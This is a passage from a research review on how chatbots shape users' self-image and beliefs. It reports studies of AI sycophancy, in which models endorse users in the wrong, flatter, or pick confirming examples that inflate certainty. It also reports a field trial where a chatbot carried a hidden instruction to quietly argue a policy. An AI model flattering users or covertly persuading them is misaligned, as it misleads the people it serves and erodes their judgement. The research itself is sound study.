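Li and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots improved how people saw themselves by leading them through exercises in gratitude and self-affirmation. They also cite research in which criticism from AI tools that rate faces made people see themselves more negatively, and negative AI feedback at work had a similar effect. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's confidence in their own decisions, which is close to a belief about ability, moved towards the confidence an AI adviser expressed. It stayed there when they later decided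 alone.

People do not accept every description a chatbot gives of them. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), novice counsellors received AI feedback on practice conversations. Many used it to check whether they were coming across as they intended, but they rejected comments that contradicted earlier ones or ignored a deliberate choice they had made. In interviews, some described effects on their confidence and their sense of themselves as professionals, though interviews can't show how large those effects were.

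Descriptions can also be too flattering to believe. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) tested an AI that rewrote people's accounts of their own situations to offer a more helpful perspective. On a five-point scale, participants rated the AI's versions 1.29 points lower than their own for how well the text matched their current selves. Many then edited the AI's text, for example by toning down language that was too positive or assertive. A chatbot may therefore improve someone's self-image more with modest claims than with glowing ones.

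### Answers tailored to a user's presumed group

Chatbots sometimes adapt their advice to a group the user seems to belong to. The models in Wohn and colleagues' study, for example, advised autistic users to stay home. Such advice doesn't explicitly describe the user's character, so the user has no description to reject. It could still change how users see themselves, because people partly infer what they are like from what they do. Someone who follows the advice and turns down several invitations may come to think of herself as unsociable.

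None of these experiments tested that possibility. *Tailored to you* (2026) randomly varied how much personal information a chatbot had, but its aim was to measure how close users felt to the chatbot. Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked women whether they believed a stereotype about women's mathematical ability, but a woman can believe the stereotype and still think she is good at mathematics herself. A direct test would randomly give people from the same group either tailored or untailored advice, then ask them to rate their own sociability or ability immediately and again some weeks later. Some participants would also need tailored advice that went against the stereotype, to separate the effect of the stereotype from the effect of feeling that the chatbot knows you.

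## What does a flattering or agreeing chatbot do to users' judgement of themselves?

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, and it replies that she showed great patience. If she did, she has learned something true about herself. If she lost her temper after ten minutes, the chatbot is being sycophantic, and she may come away with a better opinion of herself than the facts support. Her opinion rises either way, so researchers who measure only the rise can't tell whether it is warranted. They also need a standard for what her opinion should be, and the standards they have used vary a great deal.

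Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a chatbot's flattery mainly affects the user's self-concept. People often flatter each other in front of others, who may ridicule the praise. A chatbot's praise reaches only the user, which makes it a "private mirror" that nobody else can correct. The argument is theoretical, and they did not test it.

### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

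Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They compared the models' advice with replies from columnists or Reddit users, and the models' responses to the forum posts with the forum's verdicts. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

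Their measure leaves out answers that take no clear side:

endorsement rate = approving answers / (approving answers + disapproving answers)

The models approved of the user's behaviour in 51 per cent of the Reddit posts and 47 per cent of the harmful statements. According to Stanford University (2026), they endorsed users 49 per cent more often than humans did across the advice requests and Reddit posts. This must mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. Humans approved in 39 per cent of the advice requests, so the models' rate there would be about 87 per cent. However, a typical model took a clear side in only 885 of its 3,027 answers to those requests, so it openly endorsed the user in roughly a quarter of all 3,027 answers.

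Another weakness of the Reddit result is that every poster was in the wrong, so a model that is lenient with everybody looks the same as one that favours whoever is asking. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a test that can help to separate the two. They gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, each told from both sides, and in 25 per cent of them it cleared each side when that side told the story. Some of those conflicts may have had nobody at fault. The model cleared both sides in 19 per cent of conflicts when the researchers told it to put accuracy before agreement, and in 63 per cent when they told it to put agreement first.

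Naveed and Fain also had the model comment on poems, arguments and mathematical work, both with and without the user first saying that they really liked the piece. Where the two comments on a piece differed in tone, the one that followed this remark was more positive 95 per cent of the time. The piece was the same, so the extra praise can't have reflected its quality.

### Who was in the right?

In the first version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments, with 1,604 people in total, on whether a chatbot's approval changes how users judge their own conduct. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

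In the most realistic of these, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own, such as a time they had left someone out, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers told the model to treat the person's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. People who talked with the approving version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour (interval 0.22 to 0.75).

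In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves as one of the Reddit posters and read a single reply. Those who read an approving reply rated themselves more in the right than those who read a disapproving one, by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. When they then wrote to the other person in the story, 75 per cent of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approval. The effect was smaller when the conflict was the participants' own, perhaps because they remembered it and had already made up their minds.

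The gap of 1.03 points could mean that approval raised ratings, that condemnation lowered them, or both. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so the study roughly compares an ordinary chatbot with an unusually harsh one.

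In the imagined conflicts, people who felt more in the right were moving away from the forum's verdict, though that verdict is only the top comment on a website. The real conflicts had no verdict. The researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes, and some participants may well have been in the right, in which case the disapproving chatbot misled them.

The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A chatbot could probably avoid some of the harm without deciding who was right, for example by asking the user how the other person would tell the story, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

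### Better than average

A person can feel they were right in one quarrel without changing their view of their own character. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring self-concept in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They ran three experiments, with 3,285 people, using conversations about politics. Sycophantic chatbots made participants more inclined to think they were better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy.

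*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a series of experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, some with a version told to validate their views, and some with a version told to question them, while a comparison group talked about cats and dogs. The second used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the third, some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's view, and others only validated it or disagreed with it.

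The chatbots instructed to flatter users made their political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and those instructed to challenge users did the opposite. Most of this effect came from one-sided facts, while validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

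Random assignment made the groups equally intelligent on average, so if one group rated its own intelligence higher than another did, at least one of them must have misjudged itself, even without an intelligence test to compare against. A conversation about gun control also gives people hardly any evidence about their own empathy. The higher self-ratings therefore seem inflated, although they may have reflected a good mood that soon passed. Such inflation could also explain some of the drift towards GPT-4o's self-ratings.

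### How well-chosen examples create certainty

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths show mathematically how a chatbot makes even an unbiased user more certain of a belief by picking examples that fit it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman has told the chatbot about dozens of disagreements with her family and now wonders whether she is a patient person. She thinks that "patient" and "not patient" are equally likely. If she is patient, she kept her temper in 80 per cent of the disagreements; if she isn't, she kept it in 40 per cent. In fact, she isn't patient. Bayes' rule gives the odds she should believe after hearing about each incident:

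new odds = old odds × (chance of such an incident if patient / chance if not patient)

Each incident in which she kept her temper doubles the odds that she is patient, because the chances are 80 and 40 per cent. Each incident in which she lost it divides the odds by three, because the chances are 20 and 60 per cent. If the chatbot picks five incidents at random, she will typically hear about two in which she kept her temper and three in which she lost it. Her odds are then 2 × 2 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 ÷ 3, or 4 to 27, so she is 13 per cent sure that she is patient.

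Now suppose she tells the chatbot she thinks she is patient, and it picks incidents in the proportions that would be typical if she were right. In four of the five, she keeps her temper. Her odds of being patient become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 ÷ 3, or 16 to 3, so she is 84 per cent sure. After ten incidents chosen this way, she is 97 per cent sure. Every incident really happened and her arithmetic is correct, so her only mistake is to treat the incidents as a fair sample.

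Batista and Griffiths also prove that a population of such users learns nothing on average. Imagine 100 women in her position, none of them patient. Half say they are patient and half say they aren't, and the chatbot tells each about one incident chosen to match what she said. Forty of those who said they were patient hear about a time they kept their temper, as do 20 of the others. These 60 women are now 67 per cent sure that they are patient. The remaining 40 hear about a time they lost their temper, and they drop to 25 per cent. The average is still 50 per cent. If the chatbot had picked the incidents at random, the average would have fallen to 42 per cent, which is closer to the truth.

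United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another model in which an ideal reasoner is misled. The user suggests a hunch, becomes more confident when the chatbot affirms it, and returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms.

### A puzzle with a right answer

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and guessed the rule behind them. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sets of three numbers, and they guessed again after each. They rated their confidence in each guess from 0 to 100. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both rules, but can see from 2-8-14 that the guess is too narrow.

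| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule (%) | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers at random | 29.5 | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1 | −20.6 |
| To confirm the user's guess | 8.4 | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9 | +5.4 |

People did about as badly with the chatbot that had no instructions on how to choose numbers as with the one told to confirm their guesses. People who saw random numbers were five times as likely to find the rule, a difference of 24 percentage points (interval 13 to 34) that is well beyond chance. The chatbots that confirmed and contradicted guesses had clearly different effects on confidence, but the difference in how many people found the rule was not significant. Numbers chosen to contradict one guess may still fit another wrong one. For example, 2-8-14 lets people go on believing that the numbers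 have to rise.

The agreeable chatbots did harm mainly by preventing doubt that people should have had. The ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only 5.4 points, or 0.24 standard deviations, and some of that may have come from people making a similar guess three times. Among people who saw random numbers, confidence fell by 56.8 points, which was largely justified because most of them still had the wrong rule.

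Compliments seem to have mattered less. Batista and Griffiths told another version of the chatbot to praise participants' thinking enthusiastically but didn't tell it which numbers to show, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts changed people's attitudes and validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

### When agreeable advice helps

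A chatbot has little chance to be useful in three rounds of a number puzzle. Conlon and Schwardmann tested a wider range of decisions, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to give a stranger and how much tax someone owes. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made some of the decisions alone and others after about three minutes with a chatbot.

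The chatbot was sycophantic in that 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. If this pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, it would widen the gap between those who leaned opposite ways:

gap = average choice of people leaning towards more − average choice of people leaning towards less

People who decided alone were 1.03 standard deviations apart, while those who had talked with the chatbot were 0.81 apart, so the conversation had brought them closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also told a version of the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share of considerations supporting that leaning to 77 per cent. With this version, the gap was 1.00, so the extra sycophancy cancelled the effect of the advice but didn't make people more extreme than they would have been alone. Of 249 researchers who predicted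 the result, 82 per cent had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement, since there is no correct amount to give a stranger. But some tasks had right answers, and on those the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People also became more confident that they had made the best decision, so at least some of the added confidence was justified on these tasks.

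Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect chatbots to be agreeable and adjust for this. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 90 per cent of users who are right and 60 per cent of those who are wrong. Its advice is biased but still useful, because a user who knows these rates and starts out 50 per cent sure of being right should become only 60 per cent sure if it agrees, and 20 per cent sure if it disagrees. A user who wrongly believes it agrees with only 10 per cent of users who are wrong will become 90 per cent sure when it agrees. This user makes the same mistake as the woman who takes the chatbot's examples for a fair sample.

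This explanation has some support, because the chatbot moved people who used AI at least weekly further from their initial leanings than it moved less frequent users. But frequent users may differ in other ways. The 30 tasks also did not ask people to judge their own character or conduct, and on those questions a chatbot has fewer new facts to offer that might outweigh its bias.

### Confidence in everyday tasks

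Naveed and Fain had 200 Americans discuss three proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one was instructed to judge claims on their merits. Participants' confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between versions. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

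Confidence fell in 14 per cent of discussions with the objective version, 10 per cent with the strongly sycophantic version and 4 per cent with the ordinary one. The difference between the objective and ordinary versions may be evidence that independent advice makes people less sure of themselves, but the overall test for differences between the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The result for the strongly sycophantic version suggests that more agreement doesn't reliably protect confidence. Since there is no correct opinion about the four-day week, the experiment can't show whether anyone's confidence was justified.

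Another 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions, and revised their drafts. Naveed and Fain had a clearer standard for this task, because a separate model graded every draft without information about which version had given the feedback. Grades rose by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5 after revision, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions. People who received objective feedback added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary version, but their emails were not measurably better. These comparisons do not show what the writers thought of their emails. Asking them to grade their own work would show more directly whether flattering feedback leads people to overrate it.

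### Do users like flattery, and do they notice it?

People generally prefer approval to criticism. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the quality of approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher than that of disapproving ones, and trusted the chatbot more after receiving them. In Naveed and Fain's study, participants rated the strongly sycophantic version of the chatbot 4.5 out of 5 for respect and the objective version 3.7, even though the researchers had instructed the objective version to be respectful.

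People don't necessarily want as much flattery as possible. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in respect, satisfaction or trust between the ordinary chatbot and either sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Companies may already have settled on about the amount of flattery that users like. When Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models, all raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but the imbalance had not grown since 2024.

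Users often fail to notice sycophancy. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who had talked with an approving chatbot described it as "objective" or "fair" about as often as those who had talked with a disapproving one. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and challenging ones as highly biased. Noticing the sycophancy may not protect users much either. Du and colleagues cite research in which flattery from a computer made people feel better and rate the computer more highly, even when they recognised that the praise was insincere or inaccurate.

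These findings are somewhat at odds with Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation that users take a chatbot's agreeableness into account. Both could be true if people expect chatbots in general to be too agreeable but still take a particular reply at face value, especially when it is about themselves and they want it to be true.

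## Do the effects add up over weeks of ordinary use?

Most of the experiments described so far measured the effect of a single session, but many people use a chatbot every day. Small changes could build up over weeks, or each could fade before the next one comes. Suppose that one conversation a week moves a belief by d, and that a share k of any change is left a week later. After many weeks, the total change just after a conversation levels off at

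total change = d / (1 − k)

If k is 0.8, the total is five times the effect of one conversation. It is only 1.1 times that effect if k is 0.1, which is roughly the share of Democrats' new warmth towards Republicans that Lira Luttges and colleagues found remained after a week. The formula probably exaggerates the build-up, because it assumes that the tenth conversation is as effective as the first. Trials that last for weeks are a better guide, though few have measured beliefs about groups or the self.

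### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues came close to ordinary use. In the summer of 2026, the team emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a chatbot platform it had built. The platform ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and offered web search and voice conversations. Participants could also import their preferences from their usual chatbot. For four weeks they got used to the platform through paid tasks such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose slightly.

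The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's own view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to argue in only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the user was already discussing a related topic, such as jobs, taxes or automation. The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey, which 514 of the 632 took.

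Velez and colleagues tried to give quiet persuasion a good chance of working. They chose a policy that few Americans have firm views on and that fits into many everyday conversations. They also paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations.

After eight weeks, the stealth group's attitudes were 0.034 standard deviations closer to the chatbot's side than the ordinary-chatbot group's, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved attitudes about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations. The confidence interval for the stealth effect ran from just below zero to 0.069. The result is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned to test for movement toward the chatbot's side alone (a one-sided test). The true effect could be zero or twice the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to 0.36.

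### How often the topic came up

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. The team then added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for users in all three groups. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60 per cent of the stealth group. People whose chatbot argued for the policy averaged 3.0 conversations mentioning it, and those whose chatbot argued against it averaged 1.8. Mentions appeared in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

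Other political topics would have given the chatbot even fewer openings, as the platform's records show.

| Topic | Share of conversations (%) |
|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.04 |
| Immigration | 0.3 |
| War in Iran | 0.7 |
| 2026 midterm elections | 0.7 |
| Economic problems | 1.8 |
| Everyday money and work | 4.5 |

At ten conversations a week, an average user would discuss immigration about once every eight months.

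Larger collections of chat logs also suggest that politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9 per cent of 4.3 million public conversations. The definition was broad enough to include help with an official form, and the classifier tended to count borderline messages as political. The share was 3.3 per cent in conversations with public ChatGPT services and 18.7 per cent in those that users chose to share through a link. People presumably share the conversations they find most interesting, so the second figure is a poor guide to private use. None of the collections is a representative sample of users.

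Users wanted information or an explanation in 65 per cent of the political messages, and expressed an opinion or argued a point in only 9 per cent. Politics came up in 2.6 per cent of single-message exchanges with the ChatGPT services, rising to 12.4 per cent of conversations with eleven or more user messages.

Velez and colleagues cite similar figures from Anthropic for American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation.

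### Rarity is only part of the explanation

The figure of 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never heard an argument about basic income. To estimate the effect on people who did hear one, the researchers divided it by the difference that assignment made to exposure. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60 per cent who met the topic, mainly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its side. The calculation is

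effect on people who heard an argument = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

If about half of the group produced the whole effect, that half must have moved, on average, about twice as far as the group as a whole.

The 0.07 estimate requires two assumptions besides random assignment. The first is that the hidden instruction affected attitudes only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. If milder mentions also moved people in the same direction, 0.07 is too high. The second is that the instruction never prevented anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard. This is fairly safe, since fewer than one in a hundred users of the ordinary chatbot heard such an argument.

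Besides being rare, the arguments must have had less effect on the people who heard them than the open conversation did. If the effect had been the same, those people would have moved by about 0.36 standard deviations, and the average for the whole stealth group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. That is more than five times what the researchers found.

The stealth arguments probably had less effect partly because they were short. The sentences about basic income typically totalled 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in the open one. Timing may matter too, because people answered the survey straight after the open conversation, whereas a stealth argument could be weeks old. Among people who had raised a relevant topic, such as money or work, within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing an argument was 0.14. That is twice the overall figure but still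 only two-fifths of the 0.36 for the open conversation. This evidence is weaker, because people who happened to discuss those topics that day may differ from the rest. Part of the 0.36 may also reflect participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since they answered the same questions just before and just after a chatbot argued with them.

People who probably heard more arguments did not change more. Velez and colleagues replayed everyone's earlier conversations with the hidden instruction switched on, to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would provide. The top third of the stealth group by predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but the effect was no larger in the top third. That is a difference of only about one short argument per person, so a small extra effect would have been hard to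 detect.

In an earlier test on the same platform, participants did discuss the chosen topic. The researchers paid them to talk with the chatbot about social media in the third week of the familiarisation period. The chatbot argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. The first group's attitudes were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than the other group's that week and 0.10 more favourable three weeks later. After about nine weeks, the difference was 0.03 and no longer significant.

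The effect on one belief in that test faded more slowly. People who had heard the favourable case agreed less that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 standard deviations at first and 0.11 eight weeks later. People may have fewer chances to correct a belief about what scientists think than a belief about apps they use every day. But the researchers had not preregistered the test, and this was one of its five questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

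### No sign of a build-up

In seven weekly surveys during the treatment period, participants answered one of the three questions about basic income. The estimated effect each week was between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations. It was never statistically significant and did not clearly rise over time. A small build-up could still have gone undetected, because two-thirds of the stealth group had not yet encountered the topic after five weeks, and each weekly estimate had a margin of error about as large as the final effect. The researchers dropped a survey planned for four weeks after the last one because the effect was so small, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effects on attitudes to basic income lasted, including the effect of the open conversation.

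Some users seem to have noticed the slant. At the end of the eight weeks, the stealth group rated their chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs on whether it was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 higher on whether it was biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. Velez and colleagues asked about persuasion and bias only once, so they can't say whether suspicion grew over time.

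Suspicion probably doesn't explain why the quiet arguments had so little effect. The open conversation changed participants' attitudes much more, even though they were far more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them (by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with a conversation about autumn).

Changes in feelings towards opponents may not add up easily either. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) describes political dialogues with AI in two sessions. The gap between people's feelings towards allies and opponents on an issue significantly widened again between the sessions. Empathy scores rose in the first session among people whose dialogues matched their existing views, but did not rise further in the second.

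### Weeks of talking about oneself

Chatbots have many chances to praise users' judgement because users bring up their own lives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested twelve such conversations over three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Participants discussed situations in which approval could be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

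At the end, when people compared themselves with the average person, the sycophantic group rated themselves 0.06 standard deviations more favourably than the neutral group did, which was not a significant difference. The p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.17, so a small effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. The sycophantic group also rated themselves 0.11 standard deviations higher against particular people in their lives, but this too could be due to chance. Intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong, was practically the same in the two groups.

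This is hard to reconcile with Rathje and colleagues' finding that sycophantic conversations made people more inclined to think they were better than average. Those conversations were about politics, and people rated themselves much sooner afterward, so the ratings may reflect a brief lift in mood. If so, most of the effect of one conversation on people's self-ratings would have faded by the next.

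However, the sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier sessions. They did not become more certain of their own views over the three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues found more evidence that flattery changes how people see their relationships than how they see themselves.

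Memory might make a chatbot's view of the user more convincing. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. Before and after the five days, the researchers measured general self-efficacy, which is a person's belief in their own ability to cope. Self-efficacy did not differ significantly between the groups, with estimates of −0.09 standard deviations for the version with memory and 0.00 for the version with a profile.

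Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful as the days passed. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether five days of advice changed anyone's self-efficacy, only that personal information made no detectable difference. The researchers also told the models to use what participants had stated and not to guess more, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots that infer a user's gender or class and adjust their advice accordingly.

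*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that could have tested whether people came to describe themselves differently, but didn't. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. A third of them discussed a different personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which concern a person's situation and habits. The researchers asked about traits such as emotional avoidance only at the start, to see who was most affected.

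Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but again there was no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the change. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. Participants largely chose how long to talk, so people who were already lonelier may have talked more.

Two smaller studies included self-esteem, a person's overall judgement of their own worth. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. Self-esteem was not one of their main outcomes. Fewer than 80 people finished in each group, so the study could have missed a modest effect on any of these measures.

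In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people reported slightly lower self-esteem after a period of friendly chats with AI than after a period of journaling (2.63 vs. 2.72). Journaling may have raised self-esteem, so this does not show that the chatbot lowered it. The evidence for any difference is also weak, since a second analysis found the data almost equally likely with or without one.

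### A manner that users meet every day

A chatbot can argue about basic income only when the subject comes up, but its manner is present in every conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal numbers to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. It could do this by showing emotion, for example, or by claiming to have had experiences. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

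People who had used the relationship-seeking versions ended up believing more strongly that AI systems really are conscious than people who had used the colder versions, by 4.93 points on a 100-point scale. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final survey a month later. The difference in that trial was 0.88 points and not statistically significant.

This is the best sign in these trials that repetition can change a general belief when one conversation does not. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. People in the single-conversation trial answered a month after their conversation, while those in the main trial answered just after finishing theirs. One conversation might have had the same effect at first, which then faded. The belief is also about AI itself, and a chatbot that describes its feelings every day seems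 to offer direct evidence on that subject, which it can't do for beliefs about immigrants or nurses.

### From one policy to stereotypes and self-image

None of these trials measured stereotypes. The two-week experiment by Song and colleagues comes closest. Stigma fell after chatbots told participants stories about depression, but the experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot. Any claim about whether stereotypes build up in ordinary use is therefore an inference from other outcomes.

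Generalisations about people probably come up more often than any one policy. In the audit by Pawar and colleagues, up to about 12 per cent of a model's answers to questions from Reddit attributed lasting traits to a group. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would see about ten such generalisations in eight weeks, compared with the two or three mentions of basic income in the stealth group. But the questions came from forums about particular countries, so the rate in ordinary use may well be lower. The generalisations would also be spread over many groups, so a user might see a claim about immigrants no more often than the stealth group saw basic income mentioned.

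The effect of each generalisation is harder to guess. An ordinary chatbot hasn't been told to argue for a stereotype, so it may say "women prefer other fields" only once, without giving reasons or returning to the point. That remark contains less argument than the 54 words on basic income. But if a model consistently portrays secretaries as women, its examples repeat the same stereotype, as the pictures of financial managers did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment. A chatbot that generalises in one answer and stresses individual differences in the next would partly undo its own influence.

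People talk to chatbots about themselves more often than about basic income, so the rarity of exposure that limited the basic-income experiment would not prevent repeated flattery. A third of the participants in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, though only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Many others reveal something about themselves when they ask for advice about work or health. Yet self-image hardly changed among the people in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, who had twelve flattering conversations about their own lives. A self-image rests on years of experience, unlike most people's opinions of basic income, and friends, relatives and colleagues keep adding evidence between conversations.

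## What do surveys, interviews and chat logs add?

Even in the eight-week field experiment, researchers supplied the chatbot and paid people to use it. Surveys, interviews and chat logs cover people who chose their own chatbot, sometimes years ago. They can show what people use chatbots for, what users notice in the answers and what some chatbots write. They are much weaker evidence of whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs.

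### Use and trust

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, surveyed more than 2,000 British adults. One in three had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and one in 25 did so every day, according to Tech World BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025). The proportions were the same among the 2,028 British adults in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, so the two samples may be the same people.

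Other surveys give very different figures, depending on who was asked and how. The table combines figures from Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a report on young people in the UK, with figures from American surveys cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026).

| Who answered | What they reported | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | Having used AI for social companionship | 16 |
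| American adults | Using chatbots for mental health | 24 |
| British people aged 18–24 | Having used an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support | about 40 |
| American teenagers | Using generative AI for emotional support | 13 |
| American teenagers | Regularly using AI for companionship | 52 |

The two figures for teenagers differ by a factor of four, though the questions sound alike. Some respondents may count any friendly chat as companionship. Carrigan (2026), in *79% of 16-24 year olds in UK use AI tools*, criticises the British communications regulator, Ofcom, for equating conversation with companionship in its research on adults. The products are also hard to tell apart. *Talking to machines*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that general assistants and companion apps increasingly share features such as memory. Another American survey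 found that 42 per cent of teenagers had an AI companion or knew someone who did, but this doesn't show how many use one, because many respondents may know the same person.

How much trust people report also depends on the question. 67 per cent of British adults trusted language models for health information, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*. In Autonomy's survey, only one in four young people trusted their AI companion "completely" or "quite a bit". Neither figure measures how much people trust what a chatbot says about immigrants or about their own character.

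None of these questions was about whether a chatbot had changed the respondent's views. Most were about support and company, and someone who asks a chatbot for help calming down may never ask it what kind of person they are.

### Why asking people is not enough

Suppose a survey did ask about beliefs, and found that people who use a chatbot every day are more likely to think they are unusually original. The chatbot's praise might have convinced them, or people who already think they are original may enjoy a chatbot that praises their ideas and so use it more.

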